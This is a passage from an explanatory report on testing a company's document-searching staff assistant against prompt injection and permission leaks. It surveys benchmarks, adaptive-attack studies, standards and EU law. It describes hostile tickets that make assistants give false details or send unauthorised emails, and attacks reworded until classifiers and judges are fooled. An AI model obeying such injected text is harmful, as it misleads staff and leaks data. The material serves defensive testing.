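When Costa and colleagues counted successful injections, they left out attacks that only changed the wording of a text. This is reasonable for an agent that moves money, but the staff assistant mainly produces text. They acknowledge that a hostile email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. Similarly, the thermostat ticket could put the wrong phone number into an answer. The program would run as planned and no data would leave the firm, so neither CaMeL nor FIDES would block the answer.

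An assistant that only answers questions, with no tools or outbound channel, already resembles a quarantined model working alone, so CaMeL would add little to it. A design like CaMeL becomes worth building when the assistant starts sending emails or changing records. The firm could postpone that work by first launching a version that can do neither.

The labels could still help with false answers. FIDES normally treats a reply to the user as harmless, but Costa and colleagues note that the software can apply a policy to replies too. The firm could block every answer that draws on a ticket, which would stop the false phone number but make the assistant nearly useless to support staff. It could instead show a warning that an outsider wrote the source, but after a few weeks employees might ignore it, just as they approve emails by habit. The rule that account numbers may come only from a page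 finance staff control does not depend on employees' attention, and the firm could extend it to phone numbers.

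## How should a security test before release be designed and read?

A vendor can measure how often its language model follows injected instructions, but the heating firm's risk also depends on its own search, permissions, filters and tools. The firm therefore has to test the complete assistant. Testing a separate copy with the same software and settings is safest, because employees can't act on false answers produced by the test.

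### Planting documents by the routes attackers would use

Testers should plant each hostile document the way a real attacker would. For a ticket, they email the support address from an outside account and wait for the indexing pipeline to run. For a wiki page, they edit it from an ordinary employee's account. Pasting the text straight into the prompt is quicker but skips the chunking, search and filters that might stop the attack.

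The planted instructions also have to be in a realistic location. In *AgentDyn*, a test of AI agents by Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), hostile text on a website appears only in an advertising banner, which a stranger could buy. They criticise an older test for putting such text in the main text of a harmless person's site. By the same reasoning, the firm should not plant instructions in an HR officer's own notes. But it should plant some in CVs and doctors' letters if officers add those to personnel files, because outsiders write them.

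People who have not seen the planted documents should write the test questions, preferably from records of what employees really ask. Otherwise the questions may echo the hostile text and make it too easy to retrieve. Some attacks target a whole subject instead of one known question, as the long email in EchoLeak did. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of 64 attack papers had such broad targets (unknown future questions or records found by exploring), but only one of 15 evaluation papers focused on them.

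For each planted document and question, the testers record three results:

| Result | What it means | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | The hostile text entered the prompt | The log of retrieved chunks |
| Obeyed | The model did what the text asked | A marker in the answer or tool call, such as a phone number that appears nowhere else |
| Able to cause harm | The effect got past the remaining defences | The number on the employee's screen, or a request to a server the testers control |

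Suppose testers plant 100 hostile tickets. The search retrieves 60, the language model follows the instructions in 12, and an output check stops nine of the resulting attacks. Only 3% of the planted tickets cause harm, but the model followed 20% of those retrieved. If a new embedding model raised retrieval to 95 tickets, the language model would follow about 19 and about five would cause harm, even though the language model and output check were unchanged. Chang and colleagues' experiments showed how much retrieval depends on the attacker's preparation, so testers should plant both prepared and unprepared text. They can also run a separate test with the text already in the prompt to learn what happens when the search offers no protection.

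Wherever possible, testers should use ordinary code to determine whether an attack succeeded. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) checks the state of a simulated mailbox or bank account after each run instead of using a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the assistant might fool the judge too. Testers should also ask every question without the planted document, so that they don't count an ordinary mistake as a successful attack. They need to watch for outgoing requests for some time after each conversation, since ReLeak's generated files sent data out up to eight minutes later.

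### Decoy documents and a grid of roles

Permissions need a different test, because a leak can happen without hostile text. Testers can add decoys, invented documents with details that appear nowhere else. One might be a personnel file for a nonexistent employee, containing a made-up operation and a random reference code. Testers can then check the chatbot's answers for the code, which would show copying, and for the operation, which would show a leak even if the model paraphrased the file.

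The testers then sign in under each role and ask about every class of decoy:

| User | Wiki decoy | Ticket decoy | Personnel decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | Should find | Must not receive | Must not receive |
| Support employee | Should find | Should find | Must not receive |
| HR officer | Should find | Must not receive | Should find |
| Former HR officer, now in the warehouse | Should find | Must not receive | Must not receive |

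The cells marked "should find" matter as much as the others, since an assistant with a broken search would never leak anything. The last row checks for outdated permissions, so the testers should ask soon after the role changes. An HR officer should also ask about a decoy just before a warehouse worker asks the same question, in case the assistant reuses stored answers. The testers check that the answer to the HR officer gives the number of leave days and omits the operation.

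One forbidden chunk in the retrieval log counts as a failure, as in the example release condition for personnel files. A permission filter is ordinary software and tends to fail the same way every time, so asking about one decoy in 50 different wordings adds little. Testing with 50 decoys in different folders and file formats, some with missing labels, is more likely to reveal a fault.

### Harmless documents that contain instructions

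An assistant that ignored every ticket would pass any injection test. The test therefore also needs harmless documents that tell the reader to do something, such as a repair manual or a ticket in which a customer asks for a call back. Testers count how many of these documents the filters block and how many questions about them the assistant still answers correctly.

Li and colleagues built 60 tasks that an agent could complete only by following a helpful instruction in outside content, such as a request to log in first. These are some of the results with GPT-4o:

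| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The defences with the lowest attack success rates made the agent almost useless. A staff assistant that only answers questions would probably lose less of its usefulness, because it rarely has to act on an instruction in a document. But it would still not work properly if a filter removed the instructions from a repair manual.

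Usefulness can also fall during an attack. With Meta's PromptGuard 2, the agent completed 60.0% of the tasks without an attack but only 20.8% under attack. When PromptGuard 2 detected an injection, it discarded the whole document, including any information the agent needed. At the heating firm, one hostile sentence on a busy wiki page could have the same effect, so the testers should ask ordinary questions about pages that contain planted text.

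### What the public tests cover

Public tests give the firm ready-made attacks and a way to compare models, but each covers only part of the staff assistant:

| Test | Contents | What it covers | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 86,250 test prompts | Whether a model follows instructions in emails, web pages, tables, news articles and answers about code | Search, permissions and real actions |
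| SafeRAG | 100 questions about Chinese news | Search, filtering and answers when some text is misleading | Permissions and tools |
| AgentDojo | 97 tasks and 629 attack cases in its first version | Agents that use email, banking, travel and chat tools | Competition with genuine documents in a large index; users with different permissions |
| LLMail-Inject | 208,095 distinct attack prompts | The chain from retrieval to a harmful tool call | Permissions, false facts and most goals other than sending an email |

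*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIPIA, a benchmark that puts malicious instructions at the beginning, middle or end of a document and gives the document straight to the model. All 25 models tested followed some of the instructions. GPT-4 followed 31.0%, compared with an average of 11.8%, and more capable models tended to do worse. The models are old, but the test also showed that instructions at the end of a document worked best, so the firm should vary the position of its planted text.

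Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRAG*, focused on attacks that resemble normal content. They planted partial answers that crowd out fuller ones, contradictory facts, discreet advertising, and false safety warnings that tell the model to refuse. They added these to the document collection, the search results, or the text left after filtering. Attacks worked best when added to the filtered text and worst when added to the collection, where the search missed about half of the planted partial answers. A test that skips the search can therefore exaggerate the danger.

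SafeRAG combines two search results into one score:

retrieval accuracy = ½ × (share of genuine passages retrieved + 1 − share of hostile passages retrieved)

A search that returns everything scores ½ × (1 + 1 − 1) = 0.5, the same as a search that returns nothing. The first exposes employees to every attack, while the second only annoys them, so the firm should report the two shares separately.

AgentDojo measures the tasks an agent completes without an attack, the tasks it completes during one, and the attacks that reach their goal. Its usefulness scores need careful interpretation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives an example in which the injection replaced the contents of a bill the user had asked the agent to pay. No defence could have recovered the missing details, so the failed task is not evidence of how well the defence works. Li and colleagues also found that only six of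 the 97 tasks required an agent to change its plan after reading something, which favours defences that stick to a plan made in advance. The test has grown since its first version, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations of tasks and attacks, so percentages from different versions may not be comparable.

### Microsoft's email challenge

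*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of the four to the hostile ticket. It describes a public contest in which 839 participants tried to write emails that would make a simulated email assistant send a message without the user's permission. In the hardest version, the message also had to contain a profit forecast from another email.

The contest had four levels. In two of them, the assistant always read the attacker's email, as one of two messages or one of ten. In the other two, it read the email only if it ranked among the ten most relevant to the user's question. The assistant ran on Microsoft's Phi-3 or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The organisers protected it with spotlighting, a text classifier, TaskTracker (a detector that examines the model's activations), a language model acting as judge, or all four together. Participants knew how the defences worked and learned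 after each attempt which stages they had passed, but they could not see the assistant's answer.

The main phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, produced about 371,000 attempts. The assistant retrieved about 362,000 of the emails. The organisers recorded what the model did even when a detector had caught the attack:

| Result | Not detected | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 180,000 | 183,000 |
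| Assistant used the email tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Correct recipient as well | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Correct content as well | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Only 3,000 submissions, or 0.8% of all attempts, succeeded completely (bottom of the first column). The detectors stopped roughly seven of every eight attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Detected emails also triggered the tool more often than undetected ones, probably because wording explicit enough to control the model is easier to recognise. The comparison is imperfect because some participants sent harmless emails to study the defences, and spotlighting on its own detects nothing.

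A firm that took the 0.8% figure as an attacker's chance of success would badly underestimate the risk. At the hardest level with GPT-4o-mini, 60.0% of the teams that tried to beat the text classifier eventually did so, compared with 31.8% for the judge and 16.6% for all the defences together. Successful teams failed an average of 89 times before beating the classifier and 506 times before beating the judge. A test that stopped after 50 attempts would have made both defences look stronger than they were.

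In March and April 2025, the organisers ran a second phase with stronger defences, including a list that blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Nobody beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers had changed several at once, so the result does not show which change helped most.

They also checked the detectors on 1,000 real emails from the Enron archive. The text classifier flagged none of them and the judge flagged 5.0%. All the detectors together flagged 10.0%, even though the organisers had set each one to flag fewer than 5% of shorter test emails. If the heating firm receives 200 tickets a day, the full set might flag 20 ordinary ones.

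### Why fixed attack lists go stale

If every test uses the same list of attacks, developers can adjust a filter until it recognises them, and vendors may train their models on them. Li and colleagues think that many newer models were already trained on the standard AgentDojo attack. A good score may then show only that the system recognises familiar wording.

When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the contest emails on models that participants had not attacked, GPT-5 made an unauthorised tool call in 22.8% of cases and Meta SecAlign in 32.0%. In earlier tests with fixed templates, the rates were at most 0.2% for GPT-5 and less than 5% for Meta SecAlign.

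In adaptive testing, the attacker revises each attempt in response to the last result. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a language model. The software begins with known attacks and ranks them by how often they succeed. The model suggests why the best ones worked and the others failed, then writes a new version. The software tries it on the protected agent, adds the result to the ranking and repeats the process six times. The attacker sees only whether an attack succeeded, just as a criminal who asked for a payment would see only whether it arrived.

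These are the attack success rates on AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, a classifier | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter, a model that removes injected text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT, which restricts the agent to a plan | 2.6% | 6.4% |

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more resistant model, PIGuard's rate rose only from 0.0% to 4.6%.

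The result also depended on how specific the user's request was. PIGuard let through 17.3% of adaptive attacks when the user specified what to do, but 54.2% when the user left the choice of action to an outside document. In the second case, an attacker can add the malicious step as another item on a list and avoid wording that looks like an instruction. The staff assistant's test should therefore include open requests, such as "What do we need to do about this ticket?", as well as questions about a single fact.

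The firm can still run a fixed list of attacks after every change, because this takes little effort and shows whether an old weakness has returned. Before adaptive testing begins, it should decide how many attempts the testers get and tell them which defences are in place. The report should state the number of attempts, since finding no successful attack in 20 attempts is much weaker evidence of security than finding none in 2,000.

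### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases and each trial is independent, meaning that one result tells us nothing about the next. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, find the highest failure rate that is still consistent with such a result by setting this chance to 5%:

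(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true failure rate were any higher, the system would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time. The last column below shows how often a system that really fails 1% of the time would pass:

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a system with a 1% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
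| 50 | 5.8% | 61% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 55% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost 0% |

A test of 50 cases with no failures is therefore weak evidence against a 1% failure rate, since a system with that rate would pass more often than not. For larger tests, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound.

A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1.0% to about 1.6%. After fixing that failure, the developers need to test on new cases. Rerunning the same 300 does not bring the bound back to 1.0%, because the developers have adjusted the system to those cases.

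Very rare failures are hard to rule out with a few hundred test prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a system whose failure rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%. If the two rates seem equally likely beforehand, a test of 520 prompts with no failures lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%.

A skilled attacker can provide stronger evidence with fewer trials. In Kaur's illustration, an adaptive campaign would break a weak system 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. One failed campaign then lowers the probability that the system is weak from 50% to 10%. These percentages are invented, and a firm would rarely know the real ones, but they show why testers should first try their methods on a version of the assistant without defences. If they cannot break that version either, their failure to break the protected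 one is little evidence that it is secure.

### Near-copies and untested attacks

The bounds assume independent trials, but many attacks in a large test may be near-copies of each other. A filter that detects one hostile ticket will probably detect 29 rewordings of it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that a group of test questions whose results always agree counts as a single observation.

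A standard approximation for the number of independent trials is

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of cases, m is the number of versions of each attack, and ρ measures how closely their results agree, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Suppose the firm runs 300 cases without a failure, made up of ten attacks with 30 versions each:

| Agreement between versions (ρ) | Equivalent independent trials | Approximate 95% upper bound |
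|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

A test without failures gives no way to estimate ρ, because every result is the same. The usual correction for grouped questions also fails, because it relies on differences between the scores and gives a margin of error of zero when there are none. *Position* (2025) found that common methods gave unreliable intervals for grouped questions, and that only a method that modelled the groups worked across different sample sizes. A cautious firm can count only the ten attacks and report a bound of 26%.

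BIPIA's 86,250 prompts similarly come from 125 malicious instructions of 25 types, which the researchers placed at different positions in different documents. Running the same attack repeatedly shows how much the model's answers vary, but it doesn't add a new attack either.

Combining different risks can also mislead. If the firm spreads 300 questions evenly over the 12 cells of the role grid, each cell gets 25. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for one cell, such as warehouse workers and personnel files, is about 11%, even if every question is independent.

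Even 300 distinct attacks support a bound only for attacks that resemble them. If every planted ticket addresses the assistant directly, the result is weak evidence about tickets worded for a human reader, like the email that got past Microsoft's classifier in EchoLeak. The firm can partly check for this by keeping one kind of attack away from the people who adjust the filters and using it only in the final test. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest a similar split for their data, with different teams' attacks in the training and test sets.

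The bound also applies only to the average failure rate, but an attacker who finds one working attack can repeat it until the firm notices.

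## What do standards, regulators and security agencies ask for?

The heating firm's tests might show that its assistant fails in at most 1% of cases, but none of the main laws or standards sets a failure rate that counts as low enough. Some do impose duties on permissions, testing and records. Which duties apply depends mostly on what the firm uses the assistant for and whose data it holds.

### OWASP's list

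The OWASP GenAI Security Project published the current edition of its list, *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), on 3 August. It is guidance without legal force, although a customer could write it into a contract. Respan, which sells security tests, reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) that auditors and large buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline.

Earlier editions relied on a vote among practitioners. This time the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public databases and classified the 6,639 that had enough detail. The vote counted for about 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%, according to Cyber Security News. Prompt injection ranked first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop injections,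 so fewer successful ones reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried injections or victims rarely noticed them.

Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record, so it ended up seventh. The firm should probably give it a higher priority than that, because an assistant can give a wrong answer about a warranty even when nobody is attacking it.

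The entry on vector and embedding weaknesses, the closest to document retrieval, is ninth. It covers recovering text from embeddings, searches that return another customer's documents, and indexes that ignore permissions. Respan explains that OWASP keeps it separate from prompt injection because many of these attacks need no planted instructions. For the 2025 edition, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* recommended an index that enforces permissions, separate partitions for different groups of users, and retrieval logs that nobody can alter. It also advised accepting data only from trusted and verified sources, which the heating firm could not do literally without dropping its support tickets.

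According to Respan, OWASP counts leaks through retrieved chunks, tool calls, logs and response times as sensitive information disclosure, so checking only the chatbot's answers is not enough.

The numbering has changed since 2025, which can cause confusion in contracts and questionnaires. LLM08 used to mean vector and embedding weaknesses but now means hidden context exposure, the leaking of the operator's instructions and other background text. A supplier who claims to have tested for "LLM08" therefore needs to give the year of the list.

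### NIST's taxonomy and planned overlays

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025; NIST AI 100-2) sets out the attack taxonomy of NIST, the US government's standards institute. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. For generative AI, it covers direct and indirect prompt injection and the security of agents. It also describes defences and their limits. Its purpose is to give later standards and practice guides a common vocabulary. The heating firm could use its terms in a test report, but it contains no pass-or-fail criteria.

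NIST's planned control overlays should be more directly useful. An overlay selects and adapts security controls for one kind of system. NIST's overlays will build on SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls that US federal agencies must use and private firms may use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five proposed cases, including an organisation using a language-model assistant.

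That case fits the heating firm well, but NIST's project page, last updated on 20 October 2026, lists no draft for it. The discussion draft NIST (2026) issued in January covers predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications. The project was called "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" until October, when NIST renamed it to comply with an executive order that replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence".

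### The UK agency's advice

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends treating prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without special access tricks a program that has it into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models inherently confusable, so he puts more weight on ordinary software that limits what the system can do.

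The most concrete advice is a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. The heating firm's assistant would then have no access to the email tool or the personnel files while it reads a stranger's ticket. Strictly applied, the rule would also stop it comparing the ticket with the staff wiki, which the stranger can't read either, so the firm would probably have to limit the rule to tools and sensitive documents.

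David C also warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways, and against any product whose vendor claims it can "stop" prompt injection. None of this advice is legally binding.

### ETSI's baseline

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, is a European standard for AI systems that an organisation intends to deploy, including ordinary chatbots. It does not cover systems that academics build only for research. Because the heating firm builds and runs its own assistant, it would count as both "developer" and "system operator". Its HR department, which controls who may read personnel files, would be a "data custodian".

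To comply, a firm must follow every ETSI provision worded with "shall"; those worded with "should" are recommendations. The mandatory provisions require the firm to give the assistant only the permissions it needs on other systems, test it before deployment, and log what the system and its users do. The firm must also rerun evaluations on any ready-made model it plans to use, rather than rely only on the vendor's results. ETSI recommends using independent testers with relevant skills, logging changes to the operator's instructions, and repeating security tests after each major update.

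The ETSI standard is weaker on the attacks that matter most to a RAG system. Indirect prompt injection appears in the introduction but in none of the provisions. A general duty to withstand adversarial attacks covers it, but a firm could easily write a threat analysis that leaves out tickets containing malicious instructions. The standard defines data poisoning as adding malicious data to training datasets. This excludes a false page on the staff wiki, which enters the search index but not the training data.

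Compliance with the standard is voluntary. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the text, but adoption doesn't make it law. The Estonian standards body's entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), doesn't link the standard to any EU directive or regulation. The firm therefore shouldn't assume that meeting the standard also satisfies the AI Act.

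### Can injection be fully prevented?

None of these bodies claims that prompt injection can be fully prevented. David C thinks it may never be, because language models do not separate instructions from data. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP advises designers to assume the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail. ETSI notes more generally that AI systems remain at higher risk even with controls in place.

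NIST made a more limited claim in the January 2024 edition of its taxonomy, which Willison quotes in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. It found no "foolproof solution" and called for more research on the proposed defences. NIST was judging the defences of the time and left open whether somebody might find a complete one. David C's argument is about how language models work, so it would still apply to a much better-trained model of the same kind.

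A firm doesn't have to settle this before launch, because limits on tools and data still hold when an injection fools the model.

### When the EU's AI Act applies

The AI Act is binding, and EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists it as in force. But its accuracy and cybersecurity duties cover only the systems it classifies as high-risk, and they do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. The Omnibus took effect six days before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

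The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education. It is 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

From then on, Article 15 will require a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider (whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into use) must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The provider must also protect the system against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change its output. This would cover a hostile ticket, although Article 15 does not name prompt injection.

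An assistant that looks up travel rules or warranty terms is not high-risk under the Act. Classification depends on a system's intended purpose, and the high-risk purposes listed for employment include filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on promotions and monitoring performance. If the heating firm set up its assistant to rank CVs for HR officers, the assistant would probably be high-risk. An assistant that answers whether an employee qualifies for extra leave is harder to classify, because the answer could affect the terms of someone's job. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare a human decision, but not if they profile people.

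A customer chatbot that books repairs is also outside the high-risk category, but it would be high-risk if it assessed whether a customer could afford to buy a boiler on credit.

The European Commission has drafted guidance on assistants that can be used for many purposes. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, providers of these systems should exclude high-risk uses consistently in their documentation, marketing and contracts, or the stricter duties will apply. The heating firm could put such an exclusion in its staff policy, but this would be less convincing if it let HR officers use the assistant to compare applicants every week.

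Since the firm repairs gas boilers, it might also worry that its assistant counts as a safety component of a regulated product. The European Union narrowed the definition of a safety component in the Omnibus. A system intended only to assist users or make a service more efficient does not have a safety function, even if it operates inside a regulated product. A model that decides when a boiler should shut off its gas supply would have a safety function.

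Two lighter duties already apply to ordinary chatbots. Firms must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, a duty the Omnibus softened. Under Article 50, people must be told that they are dealing with an AI system unless it is obvious; according to Cobalt, this has applied since 2 August 2026. Neither duty makes the assistant harder to attack, though staff training could cover when to double-check an account number.

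### The GDPR applies already

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, covers almost every staff or customer chatbot, whether or not it is high-risk. Support tickets, personnel files and the questions of signed-in users all contain personal data. An assistant that searched only product manuals and kept no records of identifiable people could fall outside the law. Britain has kept a close equivalent since leaving the EU.

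Article 25 of the GDPR requires data protection by design and by default. An organisation must plan its safeguards when it decides how to process personal data. By default, it may use only the data that each purpose needs, and it must limit who can access it. This is a strong reason to leave personnel files out of ordinary searches and to give an HR officer the number of leave days without the diagnosis.

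Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, including a process for regularly testing whether the safeguards work. The firm may take cost and the state of the art into account, but medical details need stronger protection than a list of office phone numbers. If a warehouse worker learns about a colleague's surgery, the firm may have violated both articles even though nobody attacked the system. The maximum fine for either is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

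The GDPR also complicates the advice on logging from David C and OWASP. A full, unalterable log of the staff assistant's prompts and answers would gradually become a second copy of the personnel files, and the firm must delete personal data that it no longer needs. The firm could record the identifiers of the retrieved chunks instead of their text, and keep full prompts only for a short period. But investigators could not then reconstruct an attack if somebody had since deleted the hostile ticket.

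### Requirements compared

| Source | Status | Injection | Permissions | Testing | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP GenAI Security Project | Advice | Assume it will succeed eventually and limit the effects | Few tools, each with narrow permissions; permission-aware index (2025 text) | Covered in a separate guide | Unalterable retrieval logs (2025 text) |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Reference work | Definitions and known defences | No requirements | No requirements | No requirements |
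| NIST overlay for assistants | Planned | No draft yet | No draft yet | No draft yet | No draft yet |
| David C | Advice | Reduce its likelihood and impact | Drop to the level of whoever wrote the text | No specific test | Enough to spot suspicious activity |
| ETSI | Voluntary standard | General duty to withstand attacks | Only what the system needs | Before deployment | System and user actions |
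| AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Resist outsiders who try to change the output | No detailed rule | Before release, against thresholds set in advance | Automatic event logs and technical documentation |
| GDPR | Law, in application | Security appropriate to the risk | By default, only the data and access each purpose needs | Regular tests of safeguards | Evidence of compliance |

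### Does a failed test block release?

ETSI's standard requires firms to test before deployment, but it sets no pass mark and has no rule about what happens after a failure. Each firm chooses its controls based on its risk tolerance and the cost of implementing them.

The AI Act comes closest to setting a release condition. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds in advance and to test their systems against them before release. A system that does not meet the Act's requirements cannot lawfully go on the market or into use. A failed test could therefore block a release, but the provider chooses the threshold, which only has to suit the system's purpose.

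The GDPR has no numerical threshold either. An organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing personal data if its impact assessment finds that a high risk would remain despite its safeguards. The authority can then forbid the processing. This rule could stop the heating firm from indexing its personnel files, but it depends on the firm assessing the risk honestly.

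A universal limit on attack success, such as 1%, would mean little unless the rule also specified the attacker, because success rates vary so much with the setting and the number of attempts. But without a limit, one firm can meet ETSI's testing requirement with 20 attacks from a public list while another does a month of adaptive testing. A customer comparing the two firms' assistants therefore has to ask for the test plans as well as the results.

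## How can test results be turned into a decision to release?

No law or standard gives the heating firm a pass mark, so it has to set its own, preferably before anyone sees the results. It also needs rules for missing results, unreliable measurements and new versions that are better in one respect and worse in another. Several teams have written such rules into software called a quality gate, which takes test results and returns a release decision.

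### AGO: four outcomes and no pass by default

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate built for RAG systems. Consultants at the Italian IT company Protom Group use it to assess their clients' assistants, typically with a few dozen to a few hundred test questions.

AGO checks each answer in three ways. Ordinary code looks for faults such as a missing source or a forbidden phrase. A set of rules searches for personal data, passwords and injections. A language model then acts as a judge and scores whether the retrieved text is relevant, whether the answer keeps to it, and whether the answer addresses the question. For most checks, the consultants choose whether a failure blocks the release, sends the case to a person or is merely recorded. AGO then combines the results into one of four outcomes:

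| Outcome | When it applies to the whole test | Example at the heating firm |
|---|---|---|
| Block | At least one question has a blocking failure | An answer to a warehouse worker contains a colleague's home address |
| Not evaluable | No question produced any result | The test software crashed before recording anything |
| Manual review | At least one question has a lesser failure or no result | The judge returned an unreadable score for three of 200 answers |
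| Promote | None of the above | All 200 questions have results, and no check that counts has failed |

Missing evidence therefore never counts as a pass. If the judge crashes on the ten hardest questions, AGO sends those ten to a person instead of averaging only the other 190. It also doesn't record an unreadable score as zero, because a zero would look like a measured failure.

Some failures block a release whatever the consultants have chosen: missing passages that the question required, a wrong source or document version, forbidden phrases, personal data, passwords and other secrets, injection findings, and badly formatted output. Making these checks mandatory prevents someone from switching off an important one by mistake.

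The heating firm could not use the list unchanged. Its test includes injections by design, so it would have to record an injection finding only when the model obeyed one. Answers to an HR officer contain personal data for good reason, so the rule on personal data would have to depend on who is asking.

### Measuring whether a new version is worse

AGO also compares the new version's pass rate with the old one's. If a version passes k of n questions, AGO represents its true pass rate by the distribution Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), a curve that peaks at k/n and narrows as n grows. It then calculates the regression risk

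ρ = P(p_B < p_A − δ | data)

where p_A and p_B are the true pass rates of the old and new versions, and δ is the smallest drop that matters, 0.03 by default. AGO blocks the new version if ρ is at least 0.8 and sends it to a person if ρ is at least 0.5. A stricter profile, called decision-grade, lowers the second threshold to 0.4.

Suppose the old assistant passes 90% of the questions and the new one passes 85%. The calculation below leaves out AGO's division of questions into weighted categories:

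| Questions | Old version passes | New version passes | ρ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 17 | 0.56 | Manual review |
| 100 | 90 | 85 | 0.66 | Manual review |
| 1,000 | 900 | 850 | 0.91 | Block |

The observed drop is the same each time, but with 20 questions it amounts to a single answer and could easily be chance.

Zeloni and colleagues tested this part of the gate on simulated results. They made the new version 5 percentage points worse than the old one, equal to it, or 5 points better, and ran 1,000 comparisons for each size of test. The naive rule in the table promotes a new version unless its observed pass rate falls by more than 3 points. The AGO figures are for the decision-grade profile:

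| Questions | Worse version promoted, naive rule | Worse version promoted, AGO | Unchanged version held back, AGO | Better version promoted, AGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 48.6% | 71.5% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% | 39.3% | 85.1% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 23.8% | 99.4% |

AGO did better than the naive rule at every test size, but with 200 questions it still promoted more than one in five of the worse versions. But with the default review threshold of 0.5, it promoted 29.8% to 43.9% of them, sometimes more than the naive rule did. A firm that uses such a gate with its default settings may gain very little protection from the statistics.

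The comparison also can't help with a first release, when there is no old version. In later releases, a new version that is just as insecure as the old one would still pass. The firm therefore needs absolute requirements for security, and can use the comparison to monitor the quality of ordinary answers.

### Can a language model grade the test?

Zeloni and colleagues also measured how well the judge detects answers that the sources do not support. They used 1,200 answers from RAGBench, a public collection of 12 question sets. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that the judge gives a higher score to a supported answer than to an unsupported one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1.

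As judges, OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-nano scored 0.603 and the larger gpt-4o scored 0.783. The score for gpt-4o varied by subject, from 0.62 on legal contracts to 0.88 on questions written by experts. It scored only 0.63 on device manuals, the closest match to the heating firm's boiler manuals. At AGO's pass mark, its verdicts on the device manuals had almost no correlation with the correct labels (0.04, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

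The weak judge gave every score in the right format with a plausible explanation, and only comparing its scores with labelled answers revealed the problem. The labels may contain errors too, because they came from another language model that RAGBench's developers had calibrated against people.

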